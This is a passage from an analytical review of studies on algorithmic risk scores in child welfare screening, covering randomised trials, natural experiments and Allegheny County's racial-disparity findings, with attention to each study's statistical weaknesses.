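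| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Preventable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, though none of the changes is statistically significant by itself. The combined index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely children's values spread around the average), with a p-value of 0.046. Children whom the county removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest, a gap about nine times the size of the average effect.

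The effect of consulting the score should be larger than the effect of having access to it. If an unseen score has no effect, dividing the effect of access (0.050 standard deviations) by the share of cases in which teams recorded a score (0.73) gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. If teams looked at scores more often than they recorded them, the true effect of looking is somewhat smaller.

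Teams investigated about 30 per cent of the children whether or not the teams could see the risk scores. More surprisingly, seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate high scorers more often, and the investigation rate was much the same at every level of risk in both groups. Grimon and Mills give two good reasons. State law requires investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. The agency also already knew many high-scoring families, so it might have learned little from another visit. In the year before the referral, it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score.

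The benefit, if real, must therefore come from choosing different children at similar levels of predicted risk. The best evidence is that, among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had the score went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those in the control group (p below 0.10). No investigator visited either group after that first decision, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children whom teams with the score chose to investigate, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

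For this to reduce harm overall, the investigations must have protected children. Screened-out children made up 70 per cent of the sample and so account for about 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.050. Both groups began with the same average danger, so if teams screened out safer children, they must have investigated more endangered ones, by roughly 0.14 standard deviations. Yet, by subtraction, the investigated children later had slightly fewer hospital visits. Investigations can protect children, but the trial did not randomise them, so their protective effect here is an inference.

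### The attention explanation

Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the score summarised the family's past, which freed the team to think about what the caller had just reported. Before the trial, workers could look up nearly everything the model used, but they had to search several databases and make sense of a long history in a few minutes. The score gave them a rough idea of how serious that history was.

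They support this with a simple model of judgement. A child's true risk is *r*, and the team forms an impression *m* = *r* + *ε*, where *ε* is random error. The team's best estimate of the risk is then

E[*r* | *m*] = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, with *γ* = V(*r*) / (V(*r*) + V(*ε*))

Here *α* is the average risk of all children and V is the variance, a measure of spread. The noisier a team's impression, the closer its estimate should stay to the average. The variance of the team's remaining error is V(*r*)V(*ε*) / (V(*r*) + V(*ε*)). This is a half if both variances are 1, and it falls to a third if the tool halves the variance of *ε*. In the model, children come to harm when teams underestimate their risk, and large underestimates do the most damage, so a less noisy impression reduces harm even if the team never treats a high score as a reason to investigate.

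The model shows that such a benefit is possible, but it assumes that the tool reduces the error. Evidence for that assumption has to come from another source.

Some of the evidence comes from the teams' notes. A program sorted notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, and Grimon and Mills tested whether the topics predicted which teams in the trial had seen a score. They did so only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. Because the topics were hard to interpret, the researchers then drew up two lists of words. Mentions of siblings, other children or custody appeared in the notes for 59 per cent of the control group, and access to the score raised this by 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 65 per cent, and access raised this by 4.3 points (p = 0.039).

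The changes are small, and the second list is a poor test of the explanation. It mixes words for the current situation ("new", "now", "emergency") with words for the past ("previous", "history", "last"), so a team that had become more preoccupied with a family's record would also use more of them. The increase shows that teams talked more about time, but not that their attention moved from the past to the present. The first list has a similar weakness, since the tool displayed a separate score for each child, which might well have prompted remarks about siblings.

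The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before they have results, proposed simpler measures of attention. These included how many characters teams typed about the family's history and in the discussion, and how long they spent on each decision. The length of discussions did not change significantly. Teams may have used the same time better, but this result is little evidence that they did.

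The pattern of benefits is more persuasive. If the tool saves mental effort, it should help most with complex referrals. Grimon and Mills identified these in several ways, including by notes with a question mark or a word like "unclear", and by discussions of at least 15 minutes. By either measure, complex referrals accounted for nearly all the reduction in harm. So did children who had been to hospital for a potentially relevant reason in the previous six months. They were only 16 per cent of the sample, but their index fell by about 0.31 standard deviations, enough to produce the whole average effect of 0.05.

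That last result has other possible explanations. In the control group, children with a recent hospital visit had an index 0.55 standard deviations higher than other children, so any improvement in decisions could prevent more harm among them. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that seeing a score, whatever its value, may have reminded teams to think about the family's history. Testing this would require another group of families for whom the tool showed a reminder or a plain summary of the history instead of a score.

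### What the algorithm would have done alone

Grimon and Mills also argue that worker and tool together did better than either would have alone, a result called complementarity. The trial compared teams with the tool to teams without it. It could not include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because state law doesn't allow the county to decide by score, so the researchers estimated how such a group would have performed.

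They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the algorithm would select the top 30 per cent for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. This divides the children into four groups, according to whether the algorithm would have selected them and whether the teams investigated them.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
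| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | Use the actual outcome |

Where team and algorithm agree, the records already contain the answer. Where they disagree, the researchers made assumptions that favour the algorithm. If it would have cancelled an investigation, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off. If it would have added one, they replaced the child's harm *y* with

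max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *R* is the benefit of an investigation and *H* is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits at all. No one knows *R*, so they repeated the calculation for a range of values.

In this exercise the algorithm cannot do worse than the unaided teams, because cancelling investigations does not count against it and adding them counts in its favour. Even so, teams with access to the score had a lower harm index than the algorithm unless *R* exceeded about one standard deviation, above which the two were similar. A benefit of one standard deviation would be huge, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

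The method of comparison favoured the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Acting on the score alone would probably not have worked better, but the stronger claim that the combination beat the algorithm remains unproven. The algorithm was also a weak competitor because it predicted placement from history without access to the allegation, partly because the agency and the developers wanted workers to contribute something it lacked. A model that could use the hotline call might do better on its own. Grimon and Mills calculate that a decision-maker with perfect foresight would have outperformed the teams if investigations had large benefits, so there was room for improvement.

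They also asked whether teams should have given the score a little more weight, for example by investigating every child who scored 20. In the control group, children who scored 20 but were screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring investigation might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the index for such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams had apparently identified most of the endangered children among the high scorers without a rule. This is the most interesting evidence against a default like Allegheny's high-risk label, but it comes from a small subset of children in one county, and Allegheny's screeners may be worse at identifying such cases.

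Deciding by score would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that this would have further reduced harm to these children.

### How strong the Colorado result is

The main result is barely statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.025, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to almost zero. For injuries alone, the interval runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. Grimon and Mills recalculated the index in several ways, and the p-value mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. It rose to 0.10 when they counted each relevant hospital visit once, which is probably the most natural way to count.

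Much of the effect also depends on a few dozen children. Access to the score reduced the share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the harm index by 60 per cent, or about 20 children. The typical child in this worst 1 per cent had a high-priority hospital visit every three months, and the lowest index among them was 2.6 standard deviations above average. If 0.88 per cent of the children with access would otherwise have had that lowest value but were average instead, they would account for 0.023 of the fall of 0.050. If they would otherwise have been 5.7 standard deviations above average, they would account for all of it. An agency would want a tool that protects the most endangered children, but when the result depends so heavily on so few cases, a handful falling by chance into one trial group can change it.

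The researchers' estimate of the tool's value has the same weakness. They multiply 20 children by 62,500 dollars, a low estimate of what maltreatment costs the public per child, and get 1.25 million dollars. The tool cost about 280,000 dollars to develop and run for two years. Their calculation assumes that each child who stayed out of the worst 1 per cent was never maltreated, though they acknowledge that many may have been maltreated before the trial.

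Registration in advance limits researchers' freedom to pick the results that look best. Grimon and Mills registered the kinds of hospital visit, but not a method of combining them. Their plan also did not include the analysis of the worst 1 per cent or the separate analysis of girls and boys. They disclose all this, and their index is a standard way to combine several outcomes. Still, a p-value of 0.046 is less convincing when other reasonable choices would have given 0.10.

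Further checks support the result. For 11 per cent of the children in the group with access, teams tried to see the score but could not because the tool was temporarily unavailable, and these children did about as well as the control group. Neither the number of low-priority hospital visits nor the total number of visits changed, so families with access had probably not just become less willing to go to hospital.

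The evidence on race is much weaker than the evidence on harm. Only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black. In the control group, teams were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and this gap almost disappeared when the score was available. But some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, and the result depends on dividing scores into a lower and an upper half. The registered analysis, which used the whole scale from 1 to 20, produced a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant. The result also lost significance when the researchers added hospital records of race to the county's own records, which lacked race for 29 per cent of children.

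The randomisation also had faults. A coding error overwrote some families' assignments in the first few months, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 caused another problem. If a referral listed no mother, the software now made a separate draw for each child, and one successful draw gave the team the scores for all of them. For three siblings, this raised the chance that the team would see their scores from 1 in 2 to 7 in 8. The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings, and the two groups were similar in age, risk score and earlier hospital visits. The adjustment should have removed most of the bias, but the faults make a borderline result slightly less convincing.

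These errors arose at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which Rhema Vaithianathan leads and which also built the tool. The centre gave the researchers the scores and assignments, and the trial was part of a research programme run by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, did the analysis themselves and got the hospital records from the state's hospital association. So the developers helped run the trial but did not control its most important data.

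### Conflicting figures and earlier drafts

Grimon and Mills report two sets of figures for their main findings. In the abstract and introduction, injuries fell by 29 per cent and the index by 0.06 standard deviations, but the detailed results for the whole sample are 21 per cent and 0.05. The larger figures probably come from the children who joined in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer and whose index also fell by 0.06. Grimon and Mills otherwise rely on all the children because they had not registered this group as a separate sample. The full sample is more trustworthy, although it includes children who joined late and whose hospital visits had little time to differ.

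Earlier versions of the paper reported that access had significantly reduced health disparities between groups of children (p < 0.01). Grimon and Mills traced that result to the way a command in their statistical software handled repeated variable names. The estimates still suggest that the gaps for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children shrank by half or more, but none of these changes is statistically significant.

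The findings on how teams used the score have changed the most. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that workers were already sensitive to the risk the tool measured, and that access to it seemed to improve their targeting further. In a later draft, teams with access were slightly less inclined than those without it to favour high-scoring children for investigation (p = 0.098). This pattern disappeared when the analysis excluded 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow meeting, where nobody consulted the tool.

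The attention explanation dates from 2024 or earlier. An American Economic Association conference abstract from that year described the tool as helping workers to focus on other important features of the allegation. The explanation is hard to refute with screening rates because it is consistent with teams investigating fewer high scorers or just as many. A new trial with a specific, preregistered prediction about the notes would be a better test.

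### The Northampton trial

Supervisors in Northampton, a different US county, did act on the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the standard case records when they were deciding which child protection cases needed closer scrutiny. This is closer to how Los Angeles uses its model than to hotline screening.

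Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

An agency would hope to see this result if a score were directing attention to the right children. It is less certain whether those children were better off, because the agency both intervenes and receives the referrals used to measure success. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people reported to the hotline, so the placements themselves may explain some of the fall in referrals. Services could instead increase referrals by bringing families into contact with more professionals who are legally required to report their suspicions. If referrals fell despite this, the result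 is more encouraging.

The Colorado trial shows why it helps to have an outcome recorded outside the agency. Hospital visits of the relevant kinds fell by 13 per cent, while new referrals fell by about 5 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills found a larger but still uncertain fall of 12.5 per cent in referrals from the police, who are fairly reliable reporters, and no fall in referrals from schools. A count of referrals therefore depends partly on who is in a position to observe a family. The trial was also small, with roughly a one in five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in placements, so its failure to find one does not contradict the rise in Northampton.

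Placement is also a much more drastic response than an investigation. A misleading high score in Colorado would usually have led to an unnecessary visit at worst, but in Northampton it could have contributed to an unnecessary removal, and a fall in later referrals would not reveal that. If the model predicts placement, as most do, the extra placements would also add to the self-validation problem described in the previous section.

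### The Douglas County trial

The earliest of the three trials took place in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The county introduced its tool as a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid* by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool. Before the trial, the centre scored old referrals and found that the county had screened out many of the children with the highest scores and investigated many of those with the lowest, according to its account of the method. The tool was meant to reduce this mismatch.

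Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who had no part in developing the tool, evaluated it in a 2022 working paper that later appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources*. Workers with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but did not screen out more low-risk ones. The researchers suggest that workers worried more about missing an endangered child than about an unnecessary investigation. If so, a score can increase investigations of high-risk referrals without reducing those of low-risk ones, which is a problem for an agency that hopes to redirect a fixed number of investigators.

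The design of the Douglas County evaluation suited a study of decisions but not one of children's health. Chance determined which team had the tool on a given day, so each new report gave a family another chance of getting a score. If half the teams have the tool, a family that starts without a score and is reported twice more has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one. After a few months, many families in the control group have had scores, and any difference in children's health between the groups shrinks towards zero. The problem is worst for families with repeated referrals, who are the most likely to have a child in danger. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households to avoid this, and they also had hospital records, which the Douglas County evaluation did not use. The lack of measured health effects in Douglas County is therefore not evidence that the tool failed to help children.

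### Why workers followed the score in one place and not in another

Timing may explain part of the small response in Douglas County. Workers there were told to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before opening the tool and considering the score. By then, changing their minds meant reopening a decision the group had just agreed on. In 207 referrals that researchers recorded and transcribed, some with the score and some without, Wildeman and his co-authors found only two in which a high score changed the decision.

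But timing can't be the whole explanation, because teams in the larger Colorado county saw the score before they deliberated, and they didn't investigate cases with high scores more often either. Those teams had to agree unanimously. Their training had also taught them not to decide by the score alone, with examples of a grave allegation about a child with no history and a trivial one about a child with a long history, and they seem to have followed that advice.

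The type of decision probably matters more. A screening team judges whether a new allegation meets a legal standard, and a score based on old records has little bearing on that. Supervisors in Northampton had to decide which cases deserved more attention, and a family's history is clearly relevant to that. They could also adjust their response, for example by reviewing a case more closely or adding a service. A screening team can usually only decide whether to investigate, although the Colorado teams could also offer voluntary help. If the Northampton model predicts placement, its score would also be more relevant to the decisions that follow an investigation than to the decision to open one.

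No trial has varied any of these features while holding the others constant, and the three counties also differed in their staff, families and models. Some of the explanations would be easy to test. For example, an agency already planning a trial could randomise whether a team sees the score before or after its discussion, at almost no extra cost.

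## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments

An agency often gives a new risk score to all its screeners on the same day, which leaves no control group. Researchers can still compare decisions before and after that day, but a new law or a new manager that arrived in the same months will then look like an effect of the tool. They get further if they can find teams or families that the tool did not reach, because they can subtract whatever change happened there. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

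effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without the tool)

Suppose teams with a new score go from investigating 50 per cent of referrals to 46 per cent, while teams without it go from 45 to 44 per cent. The estimated effect is −4 − (−1), a fall of 3 percentage points. The groups can start at different rates, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool (the "parallel trends" assumption). Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

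### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

In a natural experiment, circumstances, rather than researchers, determine who gets the tool. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes one in a large county in the western United States. Screening teams met in the morning and the afternoon, but the county's software could display the risk score only in the morning. The tool went live on 16 December 2021. The researchers had about 130,000 records, one for each child in each referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

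Haim and Vaithianathan don't name the county, but it is very unlikely to be the one where Grimon and Mills ran their trial. Teams in the trial had been seeing scores since November 2020, and the developers had fitted that model to about 500,000 records, compared with about 220,000 in this study. Haim and Vaithianathan also call the trial's setting "similar" to theirs, which they probably wouldn't say if it were the same place. The two studies still have a lot in common, since both tools predict removal within two years and Vaithianathan's centre built the trial's tool.

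Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals but had no effect on high-risk ones, and that the effect faded after the first few months. Their detailed results are less clear. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of referrals investigated, adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of case.

| Risk category | Team used the score | Score was available |
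|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

As in the Colorado trial, the figures for the score's availability are more reliable than those for its use, because teams chose when to consult it. They also look closer to what an agency would want, with fewer investigations at the bottom of the scale and more near the top. The 8.5-point difference between the high and very low categories is statistically significant, so the claim that the score had no effect on high-risk referrals is doubtful.

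More seriously, the study is not really a difference-in-differences comparison, although its abstract calls it one. The county's timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions in the period before the tool arrived. They acknowledge among the limitations that this made a standard difference-in-differences estimate impossible. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 per cent, with the same average risk score. If morning teams already investigated more before then, that difference should be subtracted, but the figures needed to do so are missing. The sessions also received different kinds of referral. On quieter days the county could give an afternoon team cases that another team had no time for, and those cases may not have been typical.

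The researchers also report that using the score moved low-risk families from formal investigations to gentler, informal assessments. That would matter to parents because a formal finding can put a person on a state register and bar them from some jobs. In the simplest model that separates the risk categories, use of the score cut formal investigations of low-risk referrals by 16 points. With all the adjustments, formal investigations fell by only 1.4 points and informal assessments also fell, by 7.7 points, which is poor evidence of a shift to informal assessments. The results for repeat referrals within two years also conflict. They were 3 points less common after teams used the tool in one comparison and 5 points more common in another.

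If the effect did fade, it did so even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the tool or stopped taking it seriously, or that the model may have become less accurate. In any of these cases, a pilot of a few months would overstate the tool's long-term effect. They suggest that agencies consider a stronger rule, requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring referral unless they give reasons not to. Allegheny County has had a similar rule since 2016.

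### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate its tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) used an interrupted time series, which compares results after the start date with a projection of the earlier trend. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if no new referral arrived within two months.

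Accuracy rose for the children whom screeners chose to investigate and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. The racial gap in investigation rates narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened because the improvement was mainly among white children. The evaluation had limited power to detect changes with 17 months of follow-up, and it could not separate the software's effects from those of the rules that came with it. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) credits the tool "and accompanying policy changes" with the improvement.

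*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a much longer record, covering 79,725 referrals that the county was free to dismiss between January 2010 and September 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consulting company. Rittenhouse, the lead author, lists no such role.

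The main comparison is between referrals that involve a Black child and those that involve only white children. Because the tool was used for both groups, the comparison can show whether the gap between them changed, but not how the tool affected either group. In the raw figures, the investigation rate fell by 0.7 percentage points for white families and 4.0 points for Black families, so the original gap of 10.9 points shrank by 3.3 points. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the allegations, the children's ages and the risk scores. After adjusting for these, the original gap was 6.4 points, and it shrank by 3.1 points, or almost half.

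Most of the change came from referrals that scored 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of this to the high-risk label, which most of these referrals receive. They also found less variation among 29 screeners, a few of whom had very large racial gaps before. Across all referrals, the gap dropped sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, by contrast, the possible reduction was among low-scoring Black children.

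The gap in removals also narrowed. Before the tool was introduced, referrals involving a Black child were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this gap fell by 1.9 points. Investigators never see the score, so the tool could have caused the change only by altering which families they visited.

The county may have been becoming more even-handed anyway. To test this, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse referrals as a control group, because state law requires the county to investigate all of them whatever the score. They subtracted the change in the racial gap in removals among these referrals from the change among the rest. The estimate was still a 1.7-point reduction, about half the original gap, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3.5 points to roughly zero. The county had also deleted its abuse records from before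 2015, which left only 19 months of "before" data. The check supports the main result but does not settle the matter, and no such check is possible for screening decisions, since the county investigates every abuse referral.

A narrower gap is not necessarily good for children, because screeners could close it by ignoring endangered Black children or by visiting white families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted the cases in which screeners dismissed a referral and a child entered care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent of white referrals and from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent of Black ones. Both falls were about 0.3 percentage points, although the researchers describe them as 22 and 11 per cent, which makes white children look like the main beneficiaries. Investigations that did not lead to a removal also became less common overall, though more common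 among high-scoring referrals. These measures treat removal as a sign of harm, which has the problems described earlier, but they are some evidence that the county did not narrow the gap by neglecting Black children.

### What the score alone would have done

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the county had used the score alone to decide which children to investigate. They did their analysis independently of the county, though they relied on it for data and access. Under this hypothetical policy, the county investigates every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The table shows the share of children investigated.

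| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The score alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |

These figures are compatible with both the claim that the tool reduced disparities and the claim that workers reduced the tool's disparities, because the two claims use different baselines. The developers compare workers who have the tool with workers before they had it, and the gap falls from 11.3 to 9.0. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool on its own, which has a gap of 20.0.

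A tool with a gap of 20 points could help to bring a gap of 11 down to 9 if screeners had been treating families with the same score differently. The model gives Black families high scores more often, which widens the overall gap if everybody follows it. But the high-risk label applies equally to Black and white families with a score of 19. If screeners used to be more lenient with the white families, the label removes some of that leniency. This fits the finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the gap shrank most among families with the highest scores.

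Cheng and colleagues doubt that the tool caused the fall from 11.3 to 9.0. Other policies changed in the same years, the mix of referrals may have shifted, and workers may have narrowed the gap without the tool's help. The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues is less open to this objection than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general change in attitudes could explain their result only if it affected high-scoring referrals much more than the rest. But a policy aimed at the most serious cases could have had that effect.

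In response, Rittenhouse and colleagues call the score-only policy "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. That objection is fair when judging whether Allegheny should keep its present system, but weaker when an agency is considering whether to tie workers more closely to the score. On that question the two teams give nearly opposite advice. The developers think that the default to investigate produced much of the gain in equity, while Cheng and colleagues warn that even such partial automation could discourage useful disagreement.

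A threshold of 15 makes the score look bad, since it produces the second-largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose it because the tool labelled scores of 15 and over "high risk" and because it gave an overall investigation rate close to the real one. The workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every threshold they tried.

The levels in the table are less reliable than the order of the gaps. In the table, investigation rates rise by around 10 points for both groups after the tool's introduction, whereas in the developers' data they fall slightly. The county's later correction of its data may explain part of this difference. When Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, their main conclusions held, but the rise in the investigation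 rate was among the results that changed.

### How workers narrowed the gap

Workers disagreed with the score in both directions. They dismissed 22.3 per cent of all Black children and 17.6 per cent of all white children when the score pointed to investigation. They investigated 13.1 per cent of Black children and, calculated from the totals, about 19.5 per cent of white children when the score pointed to dismissal. (The paper gives 29.5 per cent for white children, but that appears to be the share whom workers dismissed in line with the score.) The dismissals narrowed the gap by 4.7 points and the investigations by 6.4, so more than half of the reduction came from extra investigations of white families with lower scores.

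To find out why workers made these choices, Cheng and colleagues visited the county's intake office in July 2021. They watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work, for about three hours each, and interviewed them. Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Black families have more such contact on average, so a worker who corrects for this will narrow the racial gap even if they don't consider race.

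In one observed referral, the family had a score of 20, several earlier referrals and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. A judge had ordered the referral after a child's probation hearing. The screener wanted to dismiss it because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve little. In another referral, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and there had been a similar report before. The tool recommended dismissal, but the screener planned to investigate.

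Workers differed on whether to consider race. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on it. Five screeners said they took it into account when judging whether a report was fair, because they thought people reported Black families too readily. A supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers also consulted each other over the cubicle walls about doubtful cases, and the researchers think this may have curbed individual prejudice.

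These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, and by then the county had replaced the model. The researchers also showed workers the figures on racial gaps before asking about them, which can prompt people to supply a reason after the fact. An override can also be a mistake even if it narrows the gap. By the researchers' measure of accuracy, the score alone would have been correct for 51.0 per cent of children, while workers were correct for 46.5 per cent.

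Cheng and colleagues point out that this measure favours the score. It counts an investigation as correct if the child entered care within two years or somebody referred the child again within two months, and these are close to the events that the model was trained to predict. Workers said that they were looking for signs of immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a carer on drugs. Some also objected to using these outcomes because, for example, divorced parents may report each other repeatedly out of spite, and a teenager may enter care after a quarrel at home without any abuse. The result shows that workers' decisions were less accurate than the score at predicting these outcomes, but not that workers protected children less well.

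### Income and the study of 121 counties

Most of the unfairness may arise after screening. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) cites an analysis that attributes 81 per cent of unwarranted racial disparities in foster care placement to investigators' decisions and 19 per cent to screening. Eiermann, a sociologist at Duke University, therefore studied tools that agencies use once an investigation has begun.

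The study covers just over a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states. In 116 of those counties the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that the agency will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. If the chance is above 50 per cent, the caseworker and a supervisor review the file more closely. Eiermann matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before in the same county, and compared how often investigators confirmed maltreatment. The study has no comparison group of counties without tools, as a difference-in-differences study would, because those counties differed in too many ways. Its results therefore depend on adjustments for time trends, poverty and agency funding.

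Confirmations fell by 0.8 percentage points overall, or about 4 per cent of the usual rate. The fall was 0.8 points for Black children, 1.2 for Hispanic children and a statistically insignificant 0.5 for white children. The estimates for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points, too little to detect given the uncertainty in each, so they do not show that the tools narrowed the gap between the two groups. When Eiermann left out the months nearest the adoption date, the fall for Black children disappeared.

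The concern about low-income families comes from results for the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk. Confirmations rose by 2.1 points in this group, whose members were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance. Eiermann infers from this that the tools increased intervention in poor families, but did not estimate a separate effect for poor children. Eiermann also lacked the companies' actual scores and built substitutes from the children's age, sex and maltreatment history.

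The pattern across risk groups is also a little odd. Confirmations fell noticeably only in the two lowest tenths and rose slightly in most of the others. The simple average of the ten estimates is a rise of about 0.3 points, although the main result is a fall of 0.8. Eiermann matched each group separately, so the figures need not agree exactly, but the difference in direction suggests that the results are sensitive to the matching. The rise among high-risk children could also mean that investigators were recognising real maltreatment they used to miss. Eiermann raises the possibility of more intervention in poor families, but the study cannot show whether that intervention was justified.

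Eiermann found no sign that the tools prevented later maltreatment. Children were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have another confirmed finding within 12 months, but the tools probably did not cause this, because the same rise appeared in a placebo test that set each county's adoption date a year earlier.

One screener in Allegheny told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, because wealthier people see private therapists whose records the county never receives. The county published a response saying that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. This does not fully answer the concern because, as a supervisor noted, other records, such as those of public mental health treatment, also tend to accompany poverty. The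 model that the county introduced in November 2018 no longer uses benefit records, but it still uses other records that poor families are more likely to have.

### Oregon's withdrawal and the wider objection

Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped its algorithm in 2022. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the decision to concern that the tool might disproportionately affect Black families, and add that similar worries contributed to California's decision to abandon its plans. Eiermann lists Oregon, Illinois and Los Angeles among the places where agencies gave up such tools, and writes that the agencies usually cited limited long-term effectiveness. Neither account includes an estimate of the effect of Oregon's tool on racial gaps. The withdrawal is evidence that Oregon's agency found the risk unacceptable. Allegheny's results cannot show that the agency was wrong, because Oregon's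 model, staff and rules may all have been different.

Supporters reply that the system would not be free of bias without a tool. When the 2019 evaluation came out, Vaithianathan said in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* that the tool could support decisions that "actually reduce racial disparities". Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, argued in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make 14,000 or more such decisions a year with very imperfect information. This is a good argument for giving screeners better information, but some critics object to the information the tool uses, because it records poor and Black families' contact with public agencies in far more detail than other families' lives.

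Other critics object that measuring gaps in screening takes for granted a system that already watches some communities too closely. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept part of this. They estimate that, among children with the same likelihood of entering care if left at home, screeners were still 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children after the tool was introduced, compared with 9 to 10 points before. They also acknowledge that a screening tool cannot correct for who gets reported. Black residents make up 13.5 per cent of Allegheny's population, but about half of its referrals involve a Black child.

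## What workers do when the score is wrong

Agencies that use risk scores leave the final decision to workers, partly so that they can catch the tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, a software fault created an accidental test of this by giving screeners wrong scores for many referrals over two and a half years. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners still investigated many of the referrals whose scores were too low, but it is less clear whether they noticed that anything was wrong.

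### Two error rates

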